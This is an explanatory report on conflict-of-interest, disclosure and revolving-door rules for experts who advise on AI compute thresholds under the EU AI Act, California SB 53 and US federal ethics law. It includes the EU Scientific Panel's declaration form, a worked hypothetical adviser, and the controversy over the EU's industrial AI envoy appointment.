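# Conflict-of-interest and revolving-door rules for experts who advise on AI thresholds

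## What advisers on AI thresholds do and which interests can conflict

Laws on advanced AI put their heavier duties on a small number of powerful models. They usually identify these models with an AI threshold, often an amount of computing or a revenue figure, above which a model or its developer has extra duties. Setting a threshold and deciding which models exceed it are partly technical tasks, so governments consult threshold advisers. The term covers anyone whose technical advice feeds into setting, revising or applying a threshold, whether as an employee, panel member, contractor or envoy. Some of these people have worked for the companies that the threshold affects, own shares in them or would like a job there. Others are paid by foundations that campaign for stricter rules. Conflict-of-interest rules determine who may advise, on which subjects, and what they must declare first.

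### What the line measures

Most thresholds count training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), roughly one addition or multiplication, and the largest models take more than 10^25 of them. The main attraction of this measure is that a developer can estimate it from the chips and hours it plans to use before training begins, when there is no model to test yet.

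Compute is a crude measure of how dangerous a model is. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, treats compute thresholds as an "initial filter" for models that may pose a high risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also describes them as a first step before closer evaluation, because better data, new model designs and more efficient algorithms can all raise a model's abilities without more compute. A threshold that was sensible when legislators set it therefore becomes outdated, and someone has to keep revising it.

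Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, and the law presumes that it has them once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP (European Commission, *Article 51*). The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. The developer may argue at the same time that its model exceptionally poses no such risk, and the Commission then accepts or rejects the argument (European Commission, *Article 52*).

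California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets a higher threshold and allows no such rebuttal. The copy of the statute in AGORA, a database of AI laws, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A developer above that threshold is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

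### Who can move it, and on whose advice

The Commission can change the EU's 10^25 compute threshold itself through a delegated act, which amends certain parts of a law without a new legislative process. Article 51 obliges it to do so when the threshold no longer reflects the state of the art. Its main outside advisers are the 60 independent experts on the Scientific Panel. Their tasks, listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 68*, include advising on the classification of models with systemic risk, helping with evaluation methods, and alerting the Commission to dangerous models. Members must be independent of AI providers and publish a declaration of interests. Article 68 does not give them a vote on the threshold, but they have more direct influence over individual models. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains, a simple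 majority of the panel can send the Commission a formal alert, which can lead it to designate a model as having systemic risk regardless of its compute.

The AI Act scientific panel took office in June 2026 and has not visibly worked on the threshold. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, which covers a session on 23 November 2026, lists evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control as the panel's early areas of work. It also says that members contributed questions to the Commission's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. However, a Commission page on general-purpose AI describes the threshold as "currently under review", although Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the Commission had not committed to an update despite requests from experts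 and EU governments.

In California, section 22757.14 of SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether and how to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The recommendations go to the Legislature, which alone can adopt them. Earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General rewrite the definitions by regulation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The final text gives the department only an advisory role, so any one official's conflict of interest matters less. It could still affect the definitions, because legislators without technical staff may well adopt what the department proposes.

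The department also has its own advisers, since it must take into account input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies. Section 22757.14 does not require any of them to be independent. The department must also consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These criteria raise the question of how to count compute, which can matter as much as the threshold itself. SB 53 adds the compute of later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training by trial and reward) to that of the original run. An adviser who persuaded legislators to leave out reinforcement learning would exempt some models from the law without changing the 10^26 threshold.

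### What a move is worth

If a developer's largest model used 5 × 10^25 FLOP across all stages, that total would be five times the EU threshold and half the Californian one.

In the EU, this developer must notify the Commission. RGPD's *Article 55*, a copy of the provision on a compliance website, also requires it to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and meet cybersecurity requirements. The developer has no duties under California's SB 53.

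If the Commission raised its threshold to 10^26, the developer would no longer have the extra duties unless the Commission designated the model individually. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a recommendation that favours the higher threshold, together with periodic review. The developer would be left with fewer and cheaper duties, the ones that apply to every provider of a general-purpose model. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists these as technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. Breaching them could still bring a fine of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), so a company with a turnover of €2 billion could lose up to €60 million.

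If California instead lowered its compute threshold to 10^25, the same developer would have to publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. If its revenues were above $500 million, it would also have to publish and follow a safety framework, summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, and face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Those penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so advice on the revenue threshold can be worth as much to a mid-sized company as advice on the compute threshold.

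*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates that about 30 public models were above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 and only 2 were above 10^26. Its median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 (interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (45 to 148). The paper warns that these counts do not translate directly into models within the scope of the law. As rough magnitudes, they suggest that raising the threshold to 10^26 would have freed nearly every model from the EU presumption in 2025 but would free only about half of them in 2028. A developer that keeps scaling up would get some years of lighter duties from a higher threshold, but not a lasting exemption.

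Others have a stake in the same decision. A rival far above 10^26 is subject to the EU duties either way and would rather its smaller competitor remained subject to them too. A company that sells audits or model evaluations wants the threshold to cover many developers. SB 53 does not require outside audits, but large developers must describe how they use third parties to assess risk and disclose how far outside evaluators took part, which already gives them a reason to hire such evaluators. A group that campaigns for wider coverage gains mainly by advancing its mission, though success also helps with donors. PauseAI, which wants to halt the most advanced AI development, has proposed a threshold of 10^25 in the treaty debate, and Trager and others have suggested 10^24, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety*.

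Governments have interests too. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany pressed for a higher EU threshold to ease the burden on local firms. An official on loan from a national ministry may therefore have a position on the threshold even without a financial tie to any company.

### Five interests an adviser may have

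Shares are the easiest interest to assess, because the adviser's possible gain can be roughly estimated and selling the shares ends it. An adviser with stock or options in a developer whose model was trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP gains, perhaps only a little, if the EU raises its threshold. But shares in the largest laboratory might do better if the threshold stays low and smaller competitors keep paying for compliance.

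Past employment no longer gives an adviser a financial interest unless they kept equity when they left, in which case the conflict comes from the shares. Former employees still have friendships at the company, a way of seeing the problem, and knowledge that the government badly wants. Some leave angry, and a grievance against a former employer can affect judgement as surely as loyalty can. Advisers can't dispose of these ties as they could sell shares, and only time weakens them.

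Hoped-for employment is harder to detect, because there may be nothing to disclose. An adviser who has received no offer and spoken to no recruiter may still know that a laboratory would be the best-paid next step in their career, and that being difficult could hurt their chances of being hired. The same holds for an adviser who would like to work at an audit firm or an advocacy group.

Research or salary funding can also create a conflict, whether it is a grant, a fellowship, or a post that a company or foundation pays for. Even if the funder never mentions thresholds, the funding can influence the adviser, who knows the funder's views and when the grant comes up for renewal. Company money would most naturally pull towards a higher threshold, and money from a foundation that campaigns on AI safety towards a lower one, but a funder can also hold views that go against its own financial interests.

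The last interest, public commitment to a position, involves no money. Someone who has argued in print for a threshold of 10^24 has tied their reputation to that number and would put it at risk by changing position. People reasonably disagree about whether to treat this as a conflict of interest. Those who have studied thresholds for years have usually published a view on them, so a rule against prior views would select for advisers who have not thought about the subject. According to Bertuzzi, the leading AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who by July 2025 supported revising the EU threshold. The European Commission now lists him as a member of the Scientific Panel. Readers of his advice can allow for his view because it is public, but they could not allow for an undisclosed hope of a job.

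### Conflict, bias and capture

Arguments about AI advisers often confuse conflict of interest, bias and capture. An adviser has a conflict of interest when they have an interest that could compromise their independence, or that others could reasonably think might, whether or not it does. Someone with access to the adviser's accounts and CV can establish this without reading the advice. Bias is a tendency for judgement to err in one direction. Showing it requires comparing the advice with what the evidence supports, or with the advice of similar people who don't have the same interest. A public body is captured when it has come to serve one group that it should be judging, through money, careers, information or shared outlook.

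Conflicts of interest, bias and capture can each occur without the others. An adviser who owns shares in an AI laboratory may still give impartial advice. An academic with no ties to industry may rely too heavily on compute counts because they study compute. An agency whose staff have no conflicts to declare can still be captured if everything it knows about a model comes from the company that built it.

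A conflict of interest does not prove that advice is bad. In the debate over the EU threshold, Euronews (2025) reported that the CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, wanted the "outdated compute threshold" raised. France and Germany wanted it raised for the sake of their own industries, and Bengio also thought it due for revision. Their interests differ a great deal, but whether a model at 5 × 10^25 FLOP is dangerous enough to need the extra duties depends on what such models can do, not on those interests.

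Outsiders often cannot check an adviser's recommendation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that none of the regimes it examines has an independent technical means of verifying the training compute that developers report. The link between compute and danger is even less certain. When ministers or judges cannot test a recommendation directly, they have to rely partly on the adviser's independence, so an undeclared tie does harm even if the advice was sound. If evidence shows that a kind of tie tends to bias judgement across many advisers, that is a reason for a rule about the tie, but it is only weak evidence against any particular adviser.

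### The shortage of untied experts

The simplest rule, taking advice only from people with no ties, would run into a shortage of experts. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of AI enforcement, said in October 2026 that models had become so advanced that evaluating them was ever harder and took time and very high levels of talent and expertise. Days before its enforcement powers began, the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

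People who know how to measure frontier models tend to have ties to groups with an interest in how those models are regulated. They learn mostly by working on the models, and AI companies hold the models, the training records and much of the computing power. Those who learnt outside the companies have often done so at small testing organisations, which need the companies' cooperation to get early access and frequently depend on philanthropic money from funders who favour regulation.

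The Scientific Panel is some evidence that the shortage is not absolute. The Commission filled all 60 places and describes most members as academics, with the rest in bodies linked to the public sector, independent research or civil society. Those descriptions cover only where members work now. An academic may also have company grants, an earlier job at a laboratory or a salary from a safety foundation, and a good machine learning specialist may never have been able to test a frontier model.

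Excluding all experts with ties to any interested organisation would leave a government relying on the companies' own accounts of their models, which is one route to regulatory capture. Excluding only those with ties to the laboratories would change the balance of the advice as well as its independence, because many of the remaining specialists would owe their posts to organisations that press for wider coverage.

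## Who is covered by the rules and what they must declare

Two people who give a government the same advice about a compute threshold can face very different rules, depending on their legal status. A federal employee may commit a crime by working on the matter while she owns a large stake in a company it affects. Someone who represents a trade association on an advisory committee may own any amount of the same stock without telling the government. Legal status also determines which disclosure form an adviser fills in, if any, and who can read it.

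### Four statuses in the United States

Researchers on the staff of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models for the US government, are regular federal employees, so the full set of ethics rules applies to them. These rules include a criminal ban on taking part in a "particular matter" (one focused on specific parties, or on a discrete and identifiable class of them) that would affect their own finances, with exemptions for small shareholdings. Whether they must declare those finances depends on their rank and duties. Most political appointees, and officials paid above the ordinary civil-service scale, file Form 278e, the public financial disclosure report of the Office of Government Ethics. Lower-ranking staff file the confidential Form 450 if the agency concludes that they exercise significant judgement over contracts, grants, regulation or other decisions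 with a large economic effect on outsiders. Other staff file neither form but are still subject to the ban.

A special government employee is an outsider whom an agency takes on, paid or unpaid, for no more than 130 days in any 365-day period. A professor who spends two days a month advising CAISI on how to count compute would usually have this status. The criminal ban applies to her, and she normally files the confidential form. She would file the public form only if she worked more than 60 days in a calendar year at a senior official's rate of pay.

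Representative members sit on advisory committees to speak openly for a group with a stake in the outcome, such as chip makers or consumer organisations. They are not employees, so the criminal ban does not apply and they file neither form. The exemption makes sense as long as everybody knows whom they speak for, but it also lets agencies easily avoid paperwork. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, found that some agencies had given representative status to people they wanted for their own expertise, and that nobody had screened those members for conflicts.

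The rules for individuals apply even less to contractors and grantees. If CAISI pays a company to measure a model's abilities, the company's staff are not federal employees and normally file neither form. Procurement rules instead require the agency to check the company for organisational conflicts, such as testing its own client's product. Grant recipients must tell the agency about potential conflicts, but the recipient is the university or institute, which may know little about a researcher's shares. Staff whom universities and non-profits lend to an agency under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act are easy to misclassify, because they count as federal employees for most ethics purposes even if their home institution still pays them.

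An agency can often choose among these statuses for the same expert giving the same advice. Suppose CAISI wants a scientist at an AI laboratory to advise on whether reinforcement learning should count towards training compute. If it appoints him as a special government employee, he files a disclosure form and probably needs a waiver, because his employer has a financial stake in the answer. If it puts him on a committee as his employer's representative, he files no form. If it contracts with a consultancy that also employs him, it might never learn of his interests.

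### Panel, forum and envoy in the EU

The EU has roughly parallel categories. Members of the Scientific Panel serve in a personal capacity and must meet the independence and publication duties of Article 68 of the AI Act. The Advisory Forum, according to the European Commission, gives it broader stakeholder input from industry, civil society and academia. Article 67, which creates the forum, requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests among its members, but doesn't require them to be independent or to declare anything. A forum member from a laboratory who argues for a higher compute threshold is doing what the Commission appointed them to do, much like an American representative member.

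"Special envoy" is a political title. The Commission gave its envoy for industrial AI the legal status of special adviser, which it uses for outsiders who advise individual commissioners. In a 2017 decision on special advisers, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints of maladministration by EU institutions, noted that they have the same legal duty as other EU staff to act impartially. The Commission's rules require it to check for conflicts when it appoints them but, unlike the panel rules, do not exclude people who work for AI companies.

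The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which is outside both systems, has 40 members and much shorter rules. The General Assembly resolution that created it in August 2025 requires members to serve in a personal capacity and disclose financial, professional or personal conflicts of interest. It bars UN staff from membership and allows no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation. It does not exclude employees of AI companies, and it sets neither a look-back period nor a minimum value for shares, so members largely decide for themselves what counts as a conflict. The stakes are also lower, because the panel assesses the evidence for all governments and has no power over any threshold.

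### The panel's independence test

Article 10 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the central rule for the EU panel. During the two-year term, an expert may be "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship" with a provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models if this could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) extended the bar back to the day of application and left out the condition about independence, impartiality and objectivity.

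The AI Act's definition of "provider" extends beyond the frontier laboratories to anyone who develops an AI system or general-purpose model and puts it on the market under their own name, even free of charge. A consultant to a firm that sells software for reading X-rays therefore has a problem under Article 10, although the firm has no stake in the 10^25 threshold. "Contractual relationship" is also broad, because anyone who pays for a chatbot subscription has a contract with a provider. The qualification about effect presumably exists to admit such people, and a sensible reviewer would apply it even if the call does not repeat it.

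The rule sets no waiting period, though. Under Article 10 alone, a researcher could apply to the panel days after resigning from a laboratory, or join a laboratory days after their panel term ends.

Article 10 also leaves out shares. Someone who bought stock in a listed AI company is neither its employee nor, in the ordinary sense, under contract to it. The position of former employees of unlisted laboratories is less clear. Unexercised options are a contract with the company, and shares from a staff plan often come with an agreement that restricts their sale, so a strict reading could exclude these people while admitting someone who holds ten times as much in listed stock. Nothing in the regulation suggests that its drafters meant this. If they had wanted shares to disqualify, an explicit limit would have worked better than a rule that depends on whether the shares came with a contract.

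The test does not cover grants either. A company that funds a professor's laboratory usually signs the agreement with the university, so the professor has no contract with the company. Philanthropic money is not covered because a foundation is not an AI provider.

According to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025), the Commission's October 2024 consultation draft made the absence of any conflict of interest a condition of appointment, but the final text requires only independence from providers. This matches Article 68 of the AI Act, which also requires only independence from providers.

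This change matters more than anything else in the regulation. Under the draft, a large shareholding or a grant from a campaigning foundation could have kept an applicant off the panel if a reviewer thought it might reasonably look compromising. Under the final text, the applicant declares the same interest and the Commission decides what to do about it. The stricter wording would have been hard to apply because experts without such ties are scarce. The call listed compute measurement and thresholds among the expertise sought, and nationality rules reduce the number of eligible people who have it. At least four-fifths of the members must come from the EU or from Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, while most frontier laboratories are American, Chinese or British. The drawback of the final version is that the treatment of nearly every interest except a current job now depends on the declaration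 and whoever reviews it.

### What goes on the declaration

Applicants had to submit the declaration with their application, and an incomplete form meant rejection. The form covers both actual conflicts and those that people may reasonably perceive.

The career questions cover the past five years. Applicants list employment, consultancy, legal representation and unpaid posts with organisations that have an interest in the panel's field. They also list any role in such an organisation's internal decisions and any scientific advisory board on which they had a vote.

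Applicants must declare research support from the same five-year window, whether it went to them or to their research entity. This includes grants, sponsorships, fellowships and non-monetary support. The source may be a "legal entity" (a business, or another organisation with significant commercial funding) or a "body" (a governmental, international or non-profit organisation), so a grant from a foundation that campaigns on AI safety must be declared on the same terms as one from a laboratory. The form sets no minimum amount and has no column for the amount, so a foundation that pays an applicant's whole salary can look the same as one that paid for a train ticket, unless the applicant chooses to explain.

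Experts must declare only current investments, and only those worth more than EUR 10,000 in a single company or carrying at least 5% of its votes. An applicant with EUR 9,000 in each of five AI companies therefore has no investments to declare, despite having EUR 45,000 in the industry. Neither does someone who sold a million euros' worth of shares the week before applying, which is reasonable if the concern is future gain but less so if it is loyalty. Holders of unlisted stock also have to estimate its value, and a new funding round can push a holding past the limit. Because members must update their forms whenever circumstances change, they would have to keep track of the valuation.

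Applicants then declare any intellectual property that the panel's work might affect, and their public positions. Public positions include only expert opinions or testimony given for an organisation in a regulatory, legislative or judicial process, and any post, paid or unpaid, in which the applicant represented interests or defended an opinion in the field. A policy director who lobbied for a 10^24 threshold has to list the job, but an academic who argued for the same threshold in a journal article, on nobody's behalf, probably doesn't, even if she holds the view more strongly.

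Applicants must declare family interests that they know of and that others could see as undermining their independence. "Close family" means a spouse or registered partner, children, including the spouse's, and parents. This definition excludes an unregistered partner, even one of ten years, and a brother who runs a laboratory's policy team. A candid applicant would still disclose both in response to the final question, which covers anything else that could seem to undermine independence.

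The question about past paid work refers to a "natural or legal entity", and the form defines "legal entity" by commercial funding. Only the part about unpaid posts also mentions other bodies. Read literally, the form requires a volunteer trustee of a non-profit that campaigns on AI to declare the post but exempts its salaried director. The Commission is very unlikely to have intended this, and a published CV would reveal the director's job anyway. Anyone copying the form should correct the wording.

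### Who reviews it and what can follow

The AI Office collects the forms and checks them against public information such as the applicant's publications. Under the guidance attached to the form, a declared interest is not necessarily a conflict. If the Commission's departments find a conflict, they can refuse the appointment or make it with restrictions. A restricted member may have to stay out of certain meetings, the drafting of particular opinions, or discussion and votes on some agenda items.

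Once members are appointed, the panel's secretariat identifies and manages their conflicts of interest under Article 6 of the implementing regulation. The AI Office runs the secretariat jointly with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. Under Article 7, the Commission consults the panel's chair and considers possible conflicts when it assigns members to a task. If the Commission separately hires a member to evaluate a model on its behalf, it must check for conflicts and release the member from any panel task that the evaluation could compromise. A member who breaks the rules can lose their seat, which the Commission then fills from a reserve list of suitable applicants.

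Members can also start work on their own initiative, including on the panel's formal alerts. Article 7 requires a conflict check when the Commission assigns tasks, so the check does not clearly apply to a member who starts drafting an alert about a competitor of a company in which he holds shares. The natural place to close this gap is the panel's rules of procedure, which must include rules for applying the independence principles. Another difficulty is how to count abstentions when an alert needs a majority of the whole panel.

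The AI Office receives the advice, employs the secretariat and judges the advisers' independence, which is an unusual combination. It follows from Article 68 of the Act, which, as artificialintelligenceact.eu explains, makes the Office responsible for systems to manage and prevent conflicts of interest. The Office may be slow to restrict a member whose expertise it urgently needs, or quick to restrict one whose advice it finds awkward. These are greater risks than the Office protecting the laboratories.

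Publication is the main check on conflicts of interest. Under Article 12, the secretariat must publish each member's name, CV and declarations, but not the Commission's assessment of a declaration or any restriction that followed. Readers can therefore find out that a member has shares in a laboratory without learning whether she sat out the discussion of that laboratory's model. The forms stay public only while the member serves, and technical measures are meant to keep them out of search results. The privacy statement in the call limits storage of the data to the panel's term, which ends in 2028. Unless someone archives the forms, anyone comparing members' ties with their advice after that will not have the declarations.

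The European Commission publishes the biographies and declarations of all 60 members in one PDF beside the list of names. Eleven members come from countries outside the EU and its three partners in the European Economic Area, one short of the maximum, and several of them know American and British laboratories well. Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI until 2024, and Jacob Hilton is a former OpenAI researcher. Among the Europeans, Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which tests models for laboratories before release. Article 10 does not bar people who used to work at a laboratory or who work at an evaluator, so managing these conflicts depends mostly on what the members have declared and how the Commission assessed it.

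### One researcher and three forms

A hypothetical researcher left a frontier laboratory in autumn 2023 and still holds shares in it worth EUR 40,000. She now works at a non-profit that tests AI models. Several laboratories give it free access to their models before release, and foundations that favour stricter rules provide most of its budget. In December 2026 she applies to advise on compute thresholds.

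Article 10 would not keep her off the EU panel. The evaluator is her only employer, the access agreements belong to it and not to her, and her shares don't count. Her eligibility would change if the evaluator began selling its own AI tool, such as a system that monitors other models for dangerous behaviour. She would then be employed by a provider, although she would be no closer to the laboratories than before.

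In the US, she would file the confidential form as a special government employee or the public form as a senior official. Here is how her interests, and a few variations on them, would fare:

| Interest | EU panel declaration | US public form (278e) | US confidential form (450) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory job that ended in 2023 | Yes | No: covers the current and two previous calendar years | No: covers the past 12 months |
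| Laboratory shares worth EUR 40,000 | Yes, no amount required | Yes, in a value band | Yes, no amount required |
| The same shares if worth EUR 8,000 | Only under the catch-all question | Yes | Yes |
| Salary from the evaluator | Yes in intention, doubtful in wording | Yes | Yes |
| Free model access for the evaluator | Yes, as non-monetary support | No | No |
| Foundation grants to the evaluator | Yes | No | No |
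| Her article calling for a lower threshold | Probably not | No | No |
| Her father's job at a laboratory | Yes, if it could seem to affect her independence | No | No |
| Who can read the form | Anyone | Anyone who requests it | Government officials |

The American forms cover financial interests better. Both require filers to list assets worth more than $1,000, including those of a spouse and dependent children. Filers must also list agreements about a future job and arrangements with a former employer, such as a stock plan that continues after they leave. The forms focus on money because they exist largely to help ethics officials apply the criminal ban on conflicting financial interests. That ban concerns financial gain and loss, so an old job that no longer pays anything matters little under it.

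Her American form shows only that she works for a non-profit and owns some laboratory stock. It does not show that the laboratories can end her employer's access, or that the foundations funding her employer's work want a lower threshold. These two dependencies may affect her advice more than EUR 40,000 in shares, and they could push it in opposite directions. The EU declaration covers both because its drafters borrowed from scientific advice, where grants are the usual worry, but it is vague about sums.

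None of the three forms would reveal how much she wants to return to the laboratory. The EU form requires members to report upcoming activities and the American forms require them to list agreements already made, but she could hope to return without having either to report. She may also have signed a promise on leaving not to criticise the laboratory. The forms would reveal this only if she mentioned it under the EU form's catch-all question or if it was part of an arrangement she had to list. A question about confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements would be easy to add for advisers on thresholds and would quite likely produce useful information.

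If she advised CAISI as a contractor's employee or as a representative member, she would ordinarily fill in neither US form. The evaluator's contract might lead to a check for organisational conflicts, which could well reveal the free access provided by the laboratories but would be unlikely to reveal her shares.

On these facts, the EU guidance would allow the Commission to appoint her but exclude her from any item about her former laboratory's models. Her shares create a clearer conflict there than on the general threshold, because it is harder to predict how changing that threshold would affect one company. The Commission could also refuse to appoint her, or find no conflict. If she served, the public would see the same declaration whether or not she was under restrictions.

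### Jim Hagemann Snabe, envoy for industrial AI

The clearest test of the EU's rules so far involves an adviser outside the panel. On 3 June 2026 the Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe as its special envoy for industrial AI. He has chaired the supervisory board of Siemens, the German engineering company, since 2018, and he kept that post. The envoy's job is unpaid and runs until 31 March 2027. He was to write a report on AI infrastructure, frontier AI and the use of AI in industry. He is only marginally a threshold adviser, since he has no formal role in setting the 10^25 threshold. But he advises the Commission's president on whether AI rules are too heavy, which depends partly on where thresholds are set.

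Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put "robust safeguards" in place* (2026) reported the day after the appointment that Snabe would suspend his seats on several boards while he served, including those at Google Cloud and C3.ai, an American AI software company. The Commission also said it had safeguards for the period after he left, but did not say what they were. Eunews (2026) reported that a day later a spokesperson promised "very solid, robust, and targeted safeguards" and again gave no details, citing data protection. The safeguards were still to come in the Eunews report but already existed in Agence Europe's.

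Objections came within a week. Bertuzzi (2026), in *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions*, reported that 41 centre-left members of the European Parliament had raised concerns about a potential conflict of interest. On 10 June four organisations (Transparency International EU, Corporate Europe Observatory, LobbyControl and The Good Lobby) asked the Commission to revoke the appointment. Their letter, The Good Lobby's *Revoke the appointment of the AI Envoy* (2026), is based on two rules. The Commission's rules on special advisers require each commissioner to ensure that an adviser's duties do not conflict with their outside activities. Article 11 of the EU Staff Regulations, which also applies to special advisers, forbids officials from dealing with matters in which they have a personal interest that could impair their independence.

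The organisations' factual case is mostly about Siemens. According to The Good Lobby's *The 1st EU's AI envoy has a conflict of interest*, the company spends at least EUR 3.5 million a year on lobbying in Brussels and has pressed for a narrower AI Act. Antena 3's *Scandal la Comisia Europeană*, which relays reporting by Politico, adds that Siemens was among the main supporters of removing products already covered by EU machinery law from the Act's scope. Legislators agreed to that change in summer 2026. The organisations also pointed to Snabe's seat on the board of Bloom Energy, which supplies on-site power to data centres (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026, *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*).

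These are strong grounds for saying that he has a conflict of interest as ordinarily defined, because he chairs the board of Siemens, which wants lighter AI rules, and his advice could help bring them about. They do not show that his advice is wrong or that Siemens shaped it, and they leave open what safeguard would be sufficient. The Good Lobby argues that nothing could mitigate the conflict. For the Siemens chair, this is hard to answer, because he cannot very well recuse himself from industrial AI when his whole advisory job is about it. Suspending the Google Cloud and C3.ai seats is a weaker measure than it may seem, because he can return to them in April 2027.

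The Commission's main defence, as reported by Antena 3, is that Snabe's report will be public and open to scrutiny. This has some force, because readers who know that he chairs Siemens can weigh a published argument for simpler rules much as they would weigh a paper from a trade association. The defence is weaker for what he tells commissioners in meetings and for options he leaves out. It also does not explain the secrecy about the safeguards. *EU defends naming Siemens chief Snabe as industrial AI adviser* (Borak, 2026) reports that in August the Commission told members of the European Parliament that it could not release its assessment of the potential conflict, citing privacy.

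The contrast with the Scientific Panel is awkward for the Commission. Two days before it named Snabe, it had announced the panel's 60 members, whose declarations must be published on a public website, including their shareholdings and family interests. Data protection law does not prevent this, because the implementing regulation provides a legal basis for publication and applicants knew about it before they applied. The Commission could add the same clause to its rules for special advisers and publish the next envoy's declaration without a privacy dispute. Publishing a declaration is a smaller step than publishing an internal assessment, which the Commission does not have to do for the panel either.

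Snabe himself would probably have been kept off the panel, even though a supervisory board chair is not an employee and it is a question of German company law whether he has a "contractual relationship" with the company. One defensible reason for treating an envoy more leniently is that the panel helps enforce the law against particular companies, while the envoy writes about strategy. If the Commission wanted the experience of a serving industrialist, it could also have appointed him openly as an industry representative, as it does with companies on the Advisory Forum, without the claim to impartiality that comes with being a special adviser.

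On 10 September, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry into the Commission's failure to answer the June letter, according to MLex's *Unanswered query over EU industrial AI envoy's impartiality draws in ombudsman* (2026). She gave the Commission until 29 September to reply, according to the Turkish report *AB Ombudsmanlığı yapay zeka özel temsilcisi atamasını incelemeye aldı*. In November she turned to the substance of the matter. The Ombudsman's case page, *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026), lists two issues, a failure to deal properly with conflicts of interest and a failure to be proactively transparent. Her office will examine whether the Commission identified, assessed and managed an actual or potential conflict, and it may inspect documents and meet staff, according to UA.News' *EU Ombudsman investigates Siemens chair's appointment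 as AI envoy*.

An earlier European Ombudsman inquiry into the Commission's special advisers, opened in 2016, ended with ten suggestions, including that the Commission assess conflicts more proactively and take more effective measures to reduce them. In a later case, an adviser told the Commission in May 2020 about her new role at an energy company. The Ombudsman found that the Commission's personnel department did not carry out the mandatory conflict check until August, a month after her official appointment. These cases give reason to ask when the Commission checked Snabe for conflicts and what it concluded, but it has declined to release the documents that would answer those questions.

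Snabe delivered his recommendations on 30 November 2026, four months early. StartupCafe's *UE analizează simplificarea normelor AI și alte propuneri*, drawing on the Commission's press release, lists simpler rules, easier data sharing, certification of AI models and targeted funding as ways to speed up progress, but does not mention the compute threshold. The Commission will review progress in March 2027, the month his mandate ends. He rejects the accusation of a conflict of interest and told the news agency dpa that he knows how to keep his responsibilities apart, according to cash.ch's *KI-Sonderbeauftragte der EU-Kommission will unmenschliche Jobs ersetzen*. He also says he holds shares in an American AI company, according to the same report. The Ombudsman's inquiry was still open at the start of December. Her findings do not bind the Commission, which may already have acted on his advice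 by the time she publishes them.

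## Shares in AI companies: limits, sale and waivers

The European Commission took Snabe's advice while he held shares in an American AI company. If he had advised the US government on a threshold that affected that company, he might have committed a crime under section 208 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, which bans conflicting financial interests. The ban applies to the executive branch but not to Congress or state bodies such as California's Department of Technology. An adviser subject to the ban who owns a stake can rely on an exemption for small holdings, sell the stake, stay out of the matter or ask for a waiver.

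### What section 208 forbids

An official breaks 18 U.S.C. 208 by taking part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter in which she knows she has a financial interest. The Office of Government Ethics, the federal agency that supervises ethics rules, interprets the ban in part 2640 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009), which includes worked examples.

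"Personally" means directly, which includes actively supervising a subordinate who does the work. "Substantially" means that the adviser's involvement is significant, even if it doesn't decide the outcome. The statute names recommendations and advice as forms of participation, so it is no defense for a threshold adviser that somebody else made the decision. If a CAISI engineer writes the memo on how to count reinforcement learning, and the drafters of a rule rely on it, she has participated substantially, but a colleague who only tells them how many staff are available has not. The colleague's case is almost identical to an example in the regulation, in which a personnel specialist owns $20,000 of stock in a company under investigation but gives the investigators only staffing figures.

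The matter must also have a "direct and predictable effect" on the financial interest. An effect is direct if the causal link is close and involves no speculative steps. It is predictable if there is a real possibility of gain or loss, however small. If a higher threshold saves $50 million for a company worth $100 billion, the company's value rises by 0.05% and a $20,000 stake gains about $10. In principle, a $10 gain is enough to meet this test.

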